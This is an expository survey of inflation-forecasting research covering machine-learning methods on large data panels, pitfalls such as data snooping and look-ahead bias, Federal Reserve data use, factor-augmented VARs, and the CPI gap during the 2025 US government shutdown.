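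When Stock and Watson wrote that US inflation had become harder to forecast, they meant that it had become harder to improve on a univariate forecast. Forecast errors themselves fell sharply after the early 1980s. The table shows how both can be true. The no-change forecast's squared error almost halves in the calm period, while the Phillips curve's does not change.

The relative error depends on the share of the movement in inflation that the other series can predict, so calm alone does not produce this result. If the unpredictable part had shrunk in the same proportion as the unemployment gap, the relative error would still be 0.55.

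### Random forests at home and abroad

Most of those results predate the use of machine learning on large panels. Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2021) applied several machine-learning methods to FRED-MD in *Forecasting inflation in a data-rich environment*. They found that the methods beat the usual univariate benchmarks for US CPI inflation and that random forests, which average the forecasts of many decision trees, had the smallest errors.

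The random forest's lead over simpler methods was less clear than its lead over the benchmarks. *Forecasting Dutch inflation using machine learning methods* (Berben, Rasiawan and de Winter, 2025) reports a test that starts with every method and discards those the data show to be worse than the rest. A low p-value means that a method should be discarded. Averaged over the forecast horizons, the p-value was 0.95 for the random forest and 0.77 for ridge regression, so the test usually gave no reason to discard ridge either. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Naghi and colleagues, which extended the data to 2022 and found that the random forest's advantage carried over to the United Kingdom and, less convincingly, to Canada, but weakened in the United States from 2020.

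Berben and colleagues ran a similar comparison for the Netherlands, with 129 monthly series from January 1990 to January 2024. They added four common factors and used four monthly values of each series and factor, which gave 532 candidate predictors. They tested about 60 versions of the lasso, ridge regression, random forests, factor models and other methods. Each month from January 2010, they estimated the models on the previous 18 years and forecast the 12-month inflation rate up to a year ahead. Their main benchmark extended the latest seasonally adjusted monthly inflation rate forward and added a constant.

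| Measure of inflation | Forecasts up to January 2019 | Forecasts up to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All consumer prices | Several methods beat the benchmark, and one version of ridge did at every horizon | No method beat it consistently |
| Core, and services | Fewer and smaller gains | Three versions of ridge beat it at every horizon |
| Industrial goods without energy | Most methods failed to beat it | The same three beat it at seven or more of the 12 horizons |

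The largest reduction in root mean squared error was 48 per cent. But including the pandemic and the inflation that followed had opposite effects on the results for different price indexes. Berben and colleagues suggest that their panel poorly covered energy and food prices, which drove the overall index after 2020. Announced tax changes also moved the index, and none of the models could account for them.

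Berben and colleagues found little use for random forests, but how they put the forecast together made a large difference. Suppose a forecaster wants the 12-month inflation rate three months from now. Nine of the twelve monthly price changes have already happened. If prices rose 1.8 per cent over those nine months and the model predicts 0.2 per cent for each of the next three, the forecast is about 2.4 per cent. They call this a path-average forecast. The alternative is to predict the 12-month rate in one step, which does not use the nine known changes exactly. Ridge regression was the best machine-learning method when they built the forecast from monthly changes and the worst when they predicted the 12-month rate directly.

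This also means that forecasting three months ahead is easier in the Dutch study than it would be in a study of inflation over a single future month, so the errors from the two kinds of study are not comparable.

The results also change when the benchmark is the Dutch central bank's own forecasts, which it publishes four times a year for up to ten months ahead. No method improved on them significantly for core or services inflation over the full period, although ridge regression had beaten the simple benchmark on both measures at every horizon. A few methods did beat the bank's forecasts of industrial goods prices.

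### A poor result in South Africa

In *Big data forecasting of South African inflation*, Botha, Burger and colleagues (2022) used only the 46 price indexes that make up the South African CPI, such as the one for bread and cereals, as predictors. They forecast the 12-month inflation rate over four years ending in March 2021. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Method | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
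|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.19 | 1.45 |
| Trend with changing volatility | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.21 | 1.38 |
| Ordinary regression on all 46 | 0.50 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 2.42 | 3.05 |
| Lasso | 0.39 | 0.94 | 1.56 | 2.11 | 2.28 |
| Ridge regression | 0.48 | 1.13 | 1.68 | 2.25 | 2.46 |
| Random forest | 0.51 | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Boosted trees | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
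| South African Reserve Bank | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.42 | 1.63 |

At 12 months, the random forest's mean squared error was $(1.43/1.19)^2$, or 1.44, times the random walk's. The only forecasts significantly better than the random walk came from the central bank, one and two months ahead, and from a model it uses, one month ahead. The bank's staff could use information from within the month and knew about coming changes in electricity tariffs.

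More detailed price data helped at short horizons. When ridge regression used about 210 price indexes instead of 46, its error three months ahead fell from 1.13 to 0.72, slightly below the random walk's. Its error 12 months ahead hardly changed.

These results do not directly contradict the American ones. The South African models had only about eight years of monthly data when the test began, and no series on employment, credit or output. Inflation also drifted down during the test, which worsens the forecasts of any model that predicts a return to inflation's earlier average. But the results are a reason not to assume that a method will do well wherever many series are available.

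### Price quotes and 36 economic series

*Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) forecasts monthly UK inflation one to 24 months ahead, in both calm and turbulent years. It uses a much stronger univariate benchmark. Each month, the benchmark was whichever method had recently forecast best among 64 seasonal time-series equations and a trailing 12-month average.

They set two richer forecasts against it. One used 36 monthly series, including wages, rents, exchange rates, commodity prices and interest rates. The other used the roughly 90,000 individual prices that the Office for National Statistics collects each month for the CPI. Individual products come and go, so Chen and colleagues could not follow each one as a predictor. They grouped the prices into 11 categories, such as food, and calculated 11 statistics for each category:

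1. the share of prices that had not changed since the month before, which is about 90 per cent on average across all prices;
2. the nine deciles of the price changes that did occur, which are the cut-offs that divide them into ten equal groups;
3. the average of those changes.

Twelve monthly values of each statistic gave $11 \times 11 \times 12 = 1{,}452$ predictors. Both richer forecasts came from boosted trees, a method that adds decision trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

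| Forecast | 2015–19, compared with the benchmark | 2020–24, compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 36 economic series | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 19 horizons, with errors 10.5% smaller on average |
| Price quotes | Worse at all 24 horizons | Better at 23 horizons, by up to about 40% |
| Weighted average of all three | About equal | Better at all 24 horizons, by 16% on average |

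These are mean absolute errors. A forecaster reviewing the evidence at the end of 2019 would have had good reason to drop both the economic series and the price quotes, but both became useful soon afterwards. Neither the price quotes nor the benchmark predicted the rise in inflation in 2021 and 2022. The price quotes did better during the fall that followed, when the benchmark predicted that inflation would stay high.

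Averages like the one in the last row are a practical answer to gains that come and go. Chen and colleagues updated the weights whenever an outcome became known. With three forecasts, the new weight on forecast $i$ is proportional to

$$\left(0.98\,w_i + \frac{0.02}{3}\right)e^{-0.5\,|\text{error}_i|}$$

If the weights start equal and the errors are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points, the new weights are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28. The small fixed share, $0.02/3$, keeps every weight above zero, so a forecast that has done badly for years can regain weight quickly when conditions change.

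The average was also more accurate than one large model containing all the predictors. The large model's relative error was about 20 percentage points higher before 2020 and about 4 points higher afterwards. Overfitting would produce this pattern, because the large model had to estimate all its parameters at once from ten years of data, whereas the average could put most of its weight on the univariate forecast when the other series added little.

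The price quotes themselves contributed less than the table might suggest. When Chen and colleagues added them to the average of the other two forecasts, the error after 2020 fell by an average of 2.9 per cent across horizons, and by 9.5 per cent at the best one. Adding them made almost no difference before 2020.

The pattern varies across countries. According to Berben and colleagues, a 2024 study of India by Das and Das found that random forests clearly beat a univariate model only when the data included the pandemic. The UK result and the Dutch result for core inflation were similar, but the Dutch results for the overall index showed the opposite. Large shocks may make other series more useful, but only if the panel contains information about those shocks.

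### Picking the winner afterwards

Suppose a researcher tests 60 methods that are all exactly as good as the benchmark, so each has a true relative error of 1, and chance moves each measured value by about 0.05 in either direction. If these chance movements are independent, the best of the 60 will score about 0.88 on average, which looks like a 12 per cent gain. Real methods use the same data and tend to succeed or fail together, so the effect is usually smaller but does not disappear.

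The Dutch contest tested about 60 models at 12 horizons on four measures of inflation, which makes nearly 3,000 comparisons with the benchmark. At the 10 per cent level, almost 300 of these would have looked significant even if no model truly differed from the benchmark. The success of closely related versions of ridge regression across several measures is harder to put down to luck. Berben and colleagues also chose their benchmark after seeing the results, because it had the lowest error of the simple forecasts in 23 of 48 cases, and this made it harder to beat.

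Chen and colleagues addressed part of the problem by formally testing whether the price quotes had beaten the benchmark during any stretch of six to twelve months, at any horizon. They searched 34,776 combinations of period and horizon, using only 215 months of forecasts. They then simulated how large the best result in such a search would be by luck, and the actual best result was larger than about 96 per cent of the simulated ones. Over the whole period from 2007 to 2024, however, they could not reject the hypothesis that the price quotes were no better than the benchmark.

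A test like this accounts for the search over dates and horizons but cannot account for choices about the data, which are hard to make well in advance. When Chen and colleagues left out sale prices, the forecast from price quotes improved by 2.3 percentage points before 2020 and worsened by 8.9 points afterwards. A forecaster who had compared the two versions in 2019 would have left sale prices out.

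### Many months, few episodes

The UK results for 2020 to 2024 cover 59 months but only one large rise and fall in inflation. A method that suited that episode could outperform in most of those months and still not suit the next one, which might begin with a different kind of shock.

Statisticians can adjust for the fact that neighbouring months resemble each other. If a method's advantage in one month has a correlation $\rho$ with its advantage in the month before, and the correlation fades steadily with distance, $n$ months contain about as much information as

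$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $n = 59$ and $\rho = 0.8$, that is fewer than seven. Chen and colleagues found clear evidence of such dependence in only one of the five comparisons for which they report a test, so their effective sample is probably larger. But the adjustment only tells them how precisely they have measured the average advantage in those years. It gives no information about years with a different kind of shock.

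The South African test is even shorter, at four years. That covers only two separate two-year periods, so the errors at 24 months are weak evidence about which method is better.

### Later data in earlier forecasts

A simulated forecast can also use information that nobody had at the time, such as later revisions to the data. Berben and colleagues allowed for the publication delay of each Dutch series but used revised figures, because no large dataset records the Dutch figures as they stood at each date. They think a full real-time test would be very unlikely to change the ranking of the methods. This is plausible because the inflation figures themselves are not revised, but they could not check it.

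Seasonal adjustment is a less obvious way for later data to enter a forecasting test. Statisticians estimate the usual December rise in shop sales from several Decembers, including later ones, so the adjusted figure for December 2019 in today's data file may reflect sales in December 2021. For this reason, Chen and colleagues used unadjusted series wherever they could, and they point out that Medeiros and colleagues used adjusted ones. Nobody has shown how much of the American gain comes from using adjusted series.

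Researchers can also use data from after the forecast date when they tune a method. Boosted trees need settings such as the number of trees. If a researcher tries 49 combinations and keeps the one with the lowest error over the whole test, the forecast for 2010 depends on outcomes from 2020. Chen and colleagues instead chose the settings again each month, using errors from the latest 48 months with known outcomes.

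Botha and colleagues make a more serious criticism of the American results. They say that the forecasting equation of Medeiros and colleagues uses inflation from the month just before the one being forecast, so a 12-month-ahead forecast uses inflation from 11 months after the forecast is made. When they used such an equation on South African data, machine learning beat the benchmarks, but the advantage disappeared once they removed the future values. Their experiment shows how much difference this would make, but someone would have to check the original study's code to see whether it used future values.

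Language models make the problem much harder to avoid, because a researcher can remove later figures from a panel of 128 series but cannot easily remove them from a trained model. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts*, used Google's PaLM model to produce US inflation forecasts for 2019 to 2023. Its squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. But a model trained on text from after a forecast date may have memorised the outcome, so Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici describe the forecasts as in-sample. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that language models could recall exact values of economic statistics from before the end of their training data, and that instructing them to respect a cut-off date did not prevent this.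 The safest test uses only outcomes from after the training data end, which for a recent model leaves very few inflation figures to forecast.

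## Why central banks watch thousands of series when most formal models use a few

Large panels have improved inflation forecasts in some countries and periods but not in others. Central banks nevertheless follow far more data than any of those panels contain. In 2003, Bernanke and Boivin wrote that research departments throughout the Federal Reserve System monitor and analyse "literally thousands" of series, in preliminary and revised versions and with and without seasonal adjustment. The VARs that economists used to study the Federal Reserve's decisions generally had eight variables or fewer. Even researchers who used Bayesian priors to include more series typically used fewer than 20.

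Bernanke and Boivin think the gap exists partly because it is hard to write down what a central bank does with its data. Staff use large models, small models, rules of thumb and judgement, and weigh the results informally. The argument that economists should try to close the gap rests on four claims:

1. Central banks pay to collect and analyse wide data, so they must find them useful.
2. Wide data improve forecasts.
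3. Models with few series misread the effects of monetary policy.
4. Nobody observes the state of the economy directly, and many noisy measures locate it better than a few.

Some of these claims could be true and others false. For example, data on many series might be essential for estimating the effects of a rise in interest rates but add little to a forecast of next year's inflation.

### Why a bank might pay for data

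Bernanke and Boivin list reasons for collecting data other than reducing average forecast errors. A central bank may have several objectives that shift over time, and it may be unsure which model of the economy is correct. It also needs, for political reasons, to show that it has considered everything relevant.

A central bank that worries about financial crises has good reason to follow bank lending even if lending does not help predict inflation in a normal year. By contrast, the political motive could lead a central bank to follow a series that contains no useful information. Reading one more published series also takes little effort compared with the harm a mistaken interest-rate decision could do, so a central bank might do it for a very small expected benefit. Central banks' spending on data is therefore weak evidence that using many series improves forecasts.

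### 78 series and 215 series

Bernanke and Boivin tested the forecasting claim on three panels of data. The first had 78 real-time US series covering GDP and its components, prices, money and financial markets. The second had the same 78 series as revised by December 1998. The third was Stock and Watson's panel of 215 series, also revised.

For every month from January 1970 to December 1998, they estimated three common factors from each panel and forecast 6 and 12 months ahead. The forecasting equation also included past values of the variable being forecast, always taken from the real-time data, so the forecasts differed only because the factors did. The table gives mean squared errors relative to those of an autoregression.

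| Forecast | CPI, 6 months | CPI, 12 months | Industrial production, 12 months | Unemployment, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factors from 78 real-time series | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Factors from the same 78, revised | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Factors from 215 revised series | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Four-variable VAR, no factors | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.94 |

The 78 series gave almost no gain for inflation, whether revised or not. The 215 series cut the squared error by up to a quarter. (Bernanke and Boivin's text says that the RMSE fell by up to a quarter, but their table labels the ratios as mean squared errors. In that case the RMSE at 12 months fell from 2.6 percentage points to about 2.25, or 13 per cent.)

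Bernanke and Boivin conclude that the range of data matters a great deal and that revisions matter little. But their larger panel differed from the smaller one in content as well as size. The smaller panel, with 78 series, had poor coverage of employment, hours, retail sales, housing starts, inventories, orders and earnings. These gaps probably mattered, because factors from real activity improved Boivin and Ng's inflation forecasts, but factors from prices, money and interest rates did not. A panel of 78 series that included the labour market might therefore have done much better than the one Bernanke and Boivin had.

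The evidence on revisions is also narrower than it looks. The best result in the table comes from data that no forecaster had at the time, and Bernanke and Boivin could compare real-time and revised data only for the 78 series. Many of those hardly change after publication, such as share prices, interest rates and the components of the CPI. Statisticians revise payrolls, orders and retail sales much more, and only the larger panel covered such series well.

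In *Comparing Greenbook and Reduced Form Forecasts using a Large Realtime Dataset*, Faust and Wright collected a large number of series as they stood at the time of each Greenbook, the Federal Reserve staff's internal forecast, since 1979. For inflation, the best methods using these series beat forecasts from past inflation alone, and the Greenbook beat both. This supports the claim that using many series helps, although picking the best of several methods after seeing the results makes them look more accurate than they are.

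For GDP growth, the Greenbook's advantage mostly disappeared once Faust and Wright allowed for its better knowledge of the current state of the economy. Neither the large panel nor the Greenbook then improved much on an autoregression. Following many series may therefore help a bank mainly to estimate current output growth, and much less to predict next year's.

### Averaging a model with the Greenbook

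Federal Reserve staff already use a wide range of data, so a factor model is useful to them only if it adds something to their own forecast. Bernanke and Boivin checked this by taking an equally weighted average of the two forecasts. The table gives RMSEs for quarterly CPI inflation at an annual rate from 1981 to 1995. The factor models also include past inflation, activity and interest rates.

| Forecast | Next quarter | 2 quarters ahead | 3 quarters | 4 quarters |
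|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbook | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.43 | 2.55 |
| Factor model, 78 real-time series | 2.64 | 3.10 | 2.80 | 3.11 |
| Factor model, 215 revised series | 2.55 | 2.84 | 2.77 | 2.98 |
| Half Greenbook, half 78-series model | 2.52 | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.66 |
| Half Greenbook, half 215-series model | 2.38 | 2.53 | 2.43 | 2.52 |

An average can beat both of its parts because their errors partly cancel. If the two RMSEs are $s_1$ and $s_2$ and the errors have correlation $\rho$, the average forecast has a mean squared error of

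$$\frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + 2\rho s_1s_2}{4}$$

If neither forecast is biased, the next-quarter figures in the Greenbook, 215-series and combined rows imply a correlation of about 0.6 between the staff's errors and the model's. The two were often wrong in the same direction, but far from always.

The averaged forecast using the 215 series was clearly more accurate than the Greenbook for the next two quarters and about equal after that. With the real-time series, which staff could have used, the only clear gain was in the next quarter. When Bernanke and Boivin dropped past activity and interest rates from the equation and kept only the factors and past inflation, the averaged forecast was less accurate than the Greenbook at every horizon with either set of series.

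The results were better for unemployment, where combining the Greenbook with the 215-series model and past unemployment reduced the RMSE by 5 to 8 per cent at all four horizons. The comparisons are slightly uneven because staff usually assumed that monetary policy would stay unchanged, an assumption that was not built into the factor models.

### Whether forecasts explain interest rates

A bank could also use its thousands of series for purposes other than forecasting inflation and activity. It might react directly to share prices, for instance, or to trouble in one industry. Bernanke and Boivin tested this with an equation for the Federal Reserve's policy rate $R_t$ (past interest rates left out):

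$$R_t = \phi_0 + \phi_\pi\hat\pi_t + \phi_u\hat u_t + \eta\hat R_t + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\hat\pi_t$ is forecast inflation over the next 12 months, and $\hat u_t$ is the unemployment rate forecast for six months ahead, minus its five-year average. Without $\hat R_t$, this is a forward-looking Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate according to expected inflation and activity.

To get $\hat R_t$, the interest rate one would expect given everything in the panel, they regressed the policy rate on all the factors and took the fitted value for the latest month. If the Federal Reserve used the panel only to forecast inflation and unemployment, $\hat R_t$ would add nothing once those forecasts were in the equation, and $\eta$ would be zero. The table gives the p-values for the hypothesis that $\eta$ is zero. A low value is evidence that the bank was reacting to something besides those forecasts.

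| Source of the forecasts | 1970–98 | January 1970 to October 1979 | 1983–98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 real-time series | 0.008 | 0.013 | below 0.001 |
| 215 revised series | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.001 |

The results for the 78 series are hard to interpret because that panel forecast inflation poorly, so the test may have failed because the forecasts were a bad substitute for what Federal Reserve officials expected. With the better forecasts from 215 series, expected inflation and unemployment were enough to explain policy over the whole period and in the 1970s, but not after 1983.

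Bernanke and Boivin looked for the series most closely related to the part of policy after 1983 that the model did not explain, and found mainly measures of real activity and interest rates. The Federal Reserve may have cared about particular sectors, or given the activity data a different weight in its forecasts than the model did. Interest rates could have been related to the unexplained part because investors anticipated the Fed's decisions from information that was not in the panel.

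When Bernanke and Boivin used the Greenbook's own forecasts for 1981 to 1995, they found no sign that policy reacted to anything else (p = 0.51). This suggests that most of the useful information in the wide data reached policy through the staff's forecasts. However, the Greenbook sample is shorter, and the test may have been too weak to detect a reaction.

### Higher interest rates, higher prices

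Economists often use VARs to estimate how monetary policy affects the economy. They treat the part of the policy rate that the VAR cannot predict as a policy shock, and trace what happens next. In small VARs, prices tend to rise after an unexpected increase in the interest rate, although standard theory predicts they will fall. Economists call this the price puzzle.

Christopher Sims proposed an explanation in 1992. The central bank sees signs of future inflation that are missing from the VAR, and raises interest rates in response. The increase offsets only part of the inflation, so prices still go up. A researcher without the bank's information sees interest rates rise for no apparent reason, followed by inflation.

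A simple example shows how the sign can change. Suppose the bank receives a signal $s$ of coming inflation, with variance $v$, and sets the interest rate at $R = gs + m$. The true policy shock $m$ is independent of the signal and has variance $w$. Inflation then equals $s - dR$ plus noise. If the researcher leaves out $s$ and regresses inflation on $R$, the expected coefficient is

$$-d + \frac{gv}{g^2v + w}$$

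Let $d = 0.5$ and $g = 1$, so that each extra point on the interest rate lowers inflation by half a point and the bank's response offsets half of the coming inflation. If $v$ is three times $w$, the coefficient is $-0.5 + 0.75 = 0.25$. The researcher would conclude that raising interest rates raises inflation. Including $s$ in the regression would recover the true effect, $-0.5$.

The usual remedy is to add an index of commodity prices to the VAR, on the theory that the central bank watches commodities for early signs of inflation. Bernanke and Boivin found that this removed the puzzle over their full sample but not in the data after 1983. Adding bank reserves did not help. A researcher who doesn't know which series the central bank was watching can only keep trying different ones until the puzzle goes away.

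Bernanke, Boivin and Eliasz (2004), in *Measuring the Effects of Monetary Policy*, proposed the factor-augmented VAR (FAVAR) as a more systematic solution. It adds a few common factors $F_t$ to the VAR, here shown with only the policy rate besides:

$$\begin{pmatrix} F_t \\ R_t \end{pmatrix} = A_1\begin{pmatrix} F_{t-1} \\ R_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \dots + A_p\begin{pmatrix} F_{t-p} \\ R_{t-p} \end{pmatrix} + v_t$$

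A second equation links each series $x_i$ in the panel to the factors and the policy rate:

$$x_{it} = \lambda_i F_t + \gamma_i R_t + e_{it}$$

The VAR used 13 lags and drew on 120 monthly US series from January 1959 to August 2001. With three factors, each equation has 53 coefficients. It would have 1,561 if the VAR included all 120 series directly.

Their simpler version of the method works as follows:

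1. Extract principal components from all 120 series. These contain some of the policy rate's own movements, because asset prices and other series react to it immediately.
2. Extract components from the slow-moving series only, such as wages and spending. The model assumes that these do not react to a policy shock within the month.
3. Regress the components from all 120 series on the slow-moving components and the policy rate. Subtract the part due to the policy rate to get $F_t$.
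4. Estimate the VAR. The policy shock is the part of $R_t$ that neither the past nor the current factors predict.
5. Feed in a shock of 0.25 percentage points and follow the factors and the policy rate over the following months. The second equation converts their movements into a response for each of the 120 series.

A VAR with just industrial production, the CPI and the policy rate had a strong price puzzle, meaning that prices rose after a monetary tightening. It also implied that the tightening reduced industrial production for a very long time. Adding one factor greatly reduced the puzzle, though prices still rose slightly in the first year, and industrial production eventually returned towards its old path. Using as many as seven factors made no further difference.

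It is less certain that this confirms Sims's explanation. Economists judge a solution to the puzzle by whether prices fall, as theory predicts, so a method can seem to work for the wrong reason. Bernanke and colleagues have a better argument. Adding an irrelevant factor would make the estimates less precise but would not bias them, so one would not expect the results to change much, yet they changed a great deal. However, when they estimated the factors and the VAR together with a Bayesian method, their estimate of the response of prices was very imprecise.

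The price puzzle matters for a central bank's forecasts even if a small VAR predicts inflation well when the bank behaves as usual. Staff often need to know what would happen to inflation if the bank raised interest rates by an extra percentage point, and a VAR with a price puzzle wrongly predicts that inflation would rise. Measuring policy shocks correctly has limited benefit for ordinary forecasts. In the FAVAR, these shocks accounted for at most 10.3 per cent of the variance of five-year forecast errors in the reported series other than interest rates.

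### Many measures of an unobserved economy

Central banks respond to conditions such as economic activity and underlying inflation, which no single series measures exactly. Surveys miss some firms, price indexes differ in coverage, and statisticians revise their figures. A bank that treats one series as exact will sometimes change interest rates in response to measurement error.

Suppose underlying inflation varies around 2 per cent with variance $v$, and the bank has $N$ measures of it, each with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If $\bar x$ is the average of the measures, the best estimate of underlying inflation is

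$$2 + \frac{v}{v + \sigma^2/N}\,(\bar x - 2)$$

With $v = \sigma^2 = 1$ and a single measure of 4 per cent, the best estimate is 3 per cent, because half of the deviation is probably noise. If nine measures average 4 per cent, the best estimate is 3.8 per cent. Extra measures also help the bank estimate how noisy its data are. The variance of one series is $v + \sigma^2$, but the covariance of two series with independent noise is $v$.

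Boivin and Giannoni (2010), in *On the Welfare Costs of Imperfect Information for Monetary Policy*, estimate the value of better information using a small model of the US economy in which prices and wages adjust slowly. In the model, the central bank sees only one noisy measure of inflation and one of output, while households and firms know the true state of the economy. The paper measures welfare loss as a weighted sum of the volatility of price inflation, wage inflation, output relative to its potential, and interest rates.

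They compared ways of handling the data, first under a policy rule estimated from the Federal Reserve's past behaviour and then under the best possible policy for the model.

| Policy | What the bank does with its information | Welfare loss | Typical deviation of inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical rule | Treats the two measures as exact | 7.70 | 3.3 |
| Historical rule | Allows for noise in the two measures | 2.74 | 1.7 |
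| Historical rule | Knows true inflation and output | 2.05 | 1.5 |
| Best policy | Allows for noise in the two measures | 0.98 | 0.8 |
| Best policy | Knows the true state of the economy | 0.94 | 0.8 |

Treating the measures as exact does so much harm partly because measurement errors persist. In the model, an error in measured inflation takes more than two years to shrink by half. The policy rate eventually rises by about two points for every extra point of measured inflation, so a persistent error can keep the rate at the wrong level for a long time.

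Boivin and Giannoni argue that a bank could approach full information by using very many series. Under the historical rule, this would cut the loss by a quarter, from 2.74 to 2.05. (They report a third, which is how much larger 2.74 is than 2.05.) Under the best policy, it would cut the loss by only 4 per cent.

Allowing for noise in the same two measures achieves 88 per cent of the table's reduction from 7.70 to 2.05, without any additional series. A bank would reach the full-information result only with infinitely many series whose noise did not move together. Real series often share their noise, as Boivin and Ng found, so a real panel would achieve less of the remaining reduction.

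Boivin and Giannoni think their 4 per cent is too low, because actual policy is unlikely to be the best possible. Their model makes the bank's task fairly easy. Most of its fluctuations come from changes in productivity, which move inflation and output in opposite directions, so the bank can learn a lot about what has happened from just two noisy measures. With more kinds of shock, additional series would probably be more valuable. But the bank in the model also knows exactly how the economy works, which no real bank does.

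### A machine against Greenspan

If data on many economic series contain what a central bank needs, a computer should be able to turn them into interest-rate decisions. Bernanke and Boivin built a simple "expert system" to try this and compared its results with the record of Alan Greenspan, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1987. They presented the system as an illustration and did not propose replacing policymakers.

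Each month from January 1987 to December 1998, the system re-estimated the factors from the data up to that month and forecast inflation and unemployment. It then set the policy rate with a forward-looking Taylor rule whose coefficients came from the Federal Reserve's behaviour after 1983. Bernanke and Boivin used a VAR of the economy to simulate what would have followed each decision, adding back the other shocks that had actually occurred.

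| | Average inflation | Average squared distance of inflation from 2% | Average unemployment | Average squared distance of unemployment from its five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 3.31 | 2.81 | 5.88 | 1.30 |
| Expert system | 3.38 | 4.34 | 6.03 | 1.61 |
| Expert system without gradual adjustment | 3.39 | 5.31 | 6.02 | 0.99 |

The system achieved almost the same average inflation, but inflation was much less stable. Its variance around its own average was 2.4, compared with 1.1 in the actual record. Letting the system move the policy rate immediately rather than gradually made unemployment more stable than in reality, but inflation became even less stable and the policy rate varied more than it had under Greenspan.

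Bernanke and Boivin trace the difference to particular episodes. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by more than the system would have, first in 1992–93, when financial problems were holding back the economy, and again in 1998, during the Russian financial crisis. Policymakers apparently recognised that a given interest rate was having a different effect from usual. Unemployment from 1993 to 1996 was lower than in the simulations, with no lasting effect on inflation.

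The result of the contest depends heavily on the simulated economy. The VAR assumes that households and firms would have behaved the same way under a different policy, which is plausible only if the policy was not very different. Still, the system lost even though it had the advantage of revised data. Its weakness was probably the fixed rule as much as the data, because the rule always responded the same way to a given pair of forecasts.

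### The case for small models

Economists can see more easily why a forecast has changed when the model is small. In a VAR with three variables, they can trace a higher inflation forecast to a particular series and discuss whether that makes sense. A small model also has fewer coefficients to estimate and is easier to connect to economic theory. Bernanke and Boivin name simplicity and tractability as the main advantages of small models.

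Their own results also suggest that a small model can be nearly as accurate as a large one. The VAR with four variables and no factors forecast inflation a year ahead about as well as the model with factors from 78 series. In the FAVAR, one factor reduced the price puzzle as much as seven did. Bernanke and colleagues also mention evidence that about 40 carefully screened series can forecast as well as about 120, or perhaps slightly better. They add that the screening was largely ad hoc and that using all the series reduced accuracy only a little, if at all.

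It is hard to know which few series to use. Commodity prices seemed to solve the price puzzle until researchers looked at data from after 1983. Using a large panel somewhat reduces the risk of choosing the wrong series, because the forecaster does not have to rely entirely on one indicator.

A central bank can also use a small model and still watch many series. Inflation, activity and interest rates may be enough for a forecast most of the time, while staff watch the other series to notice when something unusual is happening, as in 1992 or 1998. This monitoring would rarely improve a model's average score, so the usual forecasting tests measure its value poorly.

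### When the price index failed

A small model is especially vulnerable if one of its series is interrupted. During the US government shutdown of 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no consumer prices from 1 October to 12 November. It issued no CPI release for October, and most of the index's components have no figure for that month.

The consequences for rents lasted until the following spring. The Bureau divides its sample of homes into six groups and surveys each every six months. It takes the sixth root of the six-month change in rent to get an average monthly change, and adds this to the index. If rents in one group rise 1.5 per cent in six months, for example, the index rises by about 0.25 per cent.

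The Bureau had last collected rents in April for the homes it was due to survey in October 2025. It had no new figures for October, so it followed its standard procedure and copied the April rents forward, which made rents look unchanged. The index stayed too low until the Bureau surveyed the same homes again in April 2026. The Bureau later recalculated the index using several other ways of filling the gap, such as using November's change for October or extending the past trend of the same group of homes. The table shows the 12-month change in rents, in per cent.

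| Month | Published index | Lowest alternative | Highest alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| October 2025 | 3.02 | 3.27 | 3.56 |
| March 2026 | 2.56 | 2.81 | 3.11 |
| April 2026 | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.81 |

A forecaster who took the published figures at face value in March would have underestimated rent inflation, probably by a quarter to half a percentage point. The published index then rose 0.49 per cent in April, an annual rate of almost 6 per cent, because it was catching up. A forecaster using a model based on monthly changes could have mistaken this for a surge in rents.

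The Bureau of Labor Statistics knew that unchanged rents were unlikely. It kept to the standard procedure because it had little time, its computer systems could not easily handle another method, and a change of this size would have required public consultation. It also worried that people might see an untested, last-minute adjustment as data manipulation.

Forecasters had to decide for themselves how to handle the gap. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland runs a model that estimates current inflation before the official figures come out. Its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025) explains that staff filled in October with the model's own estimates, then calculated November's inflation from the estimated October price level and the official November one. The Cleveland Fed describes both monthly figures as model-dependent and unofficial.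 If the October estimate was too high, the November figure would be too low by about the same amount, and both errors would enter later forecasts.

Other data could help check such estimates, but only if they come from a different source. Several of FRED-MD's price series are parts of the CPI, so they depend on the same price collectors. The shutdown also stopped the survey of household spending that the Bureau uses to set the CPI's weights. Private companies continued to gather prices and rents. According to MIT Sloan's *What happens when US economic data becomes unreliable*, private data can complement official statistics but not fully replace them.

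## Judgement in central-bank forecasts, and how accurate it has been

Judgement here means any part of a forecast that a person sets without a stated rule. For example, when the US price index was missing a month in 2025, forecasters had to decide for themselves how to fill the gap. Central-bank staff make such decisions in every forecast, even when the data are complete.

### Forms of judgement

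People use judgement at several stages of a forecast:

1. They choose the data and the models, and decide which model to believe when two disagree.
2. They adjust the result of an equation.
3. They set the future path of something the model takes as given, such as energy prices or the central bank's own interest rate.
4. A policy committee approves the forecast, and may change it first.

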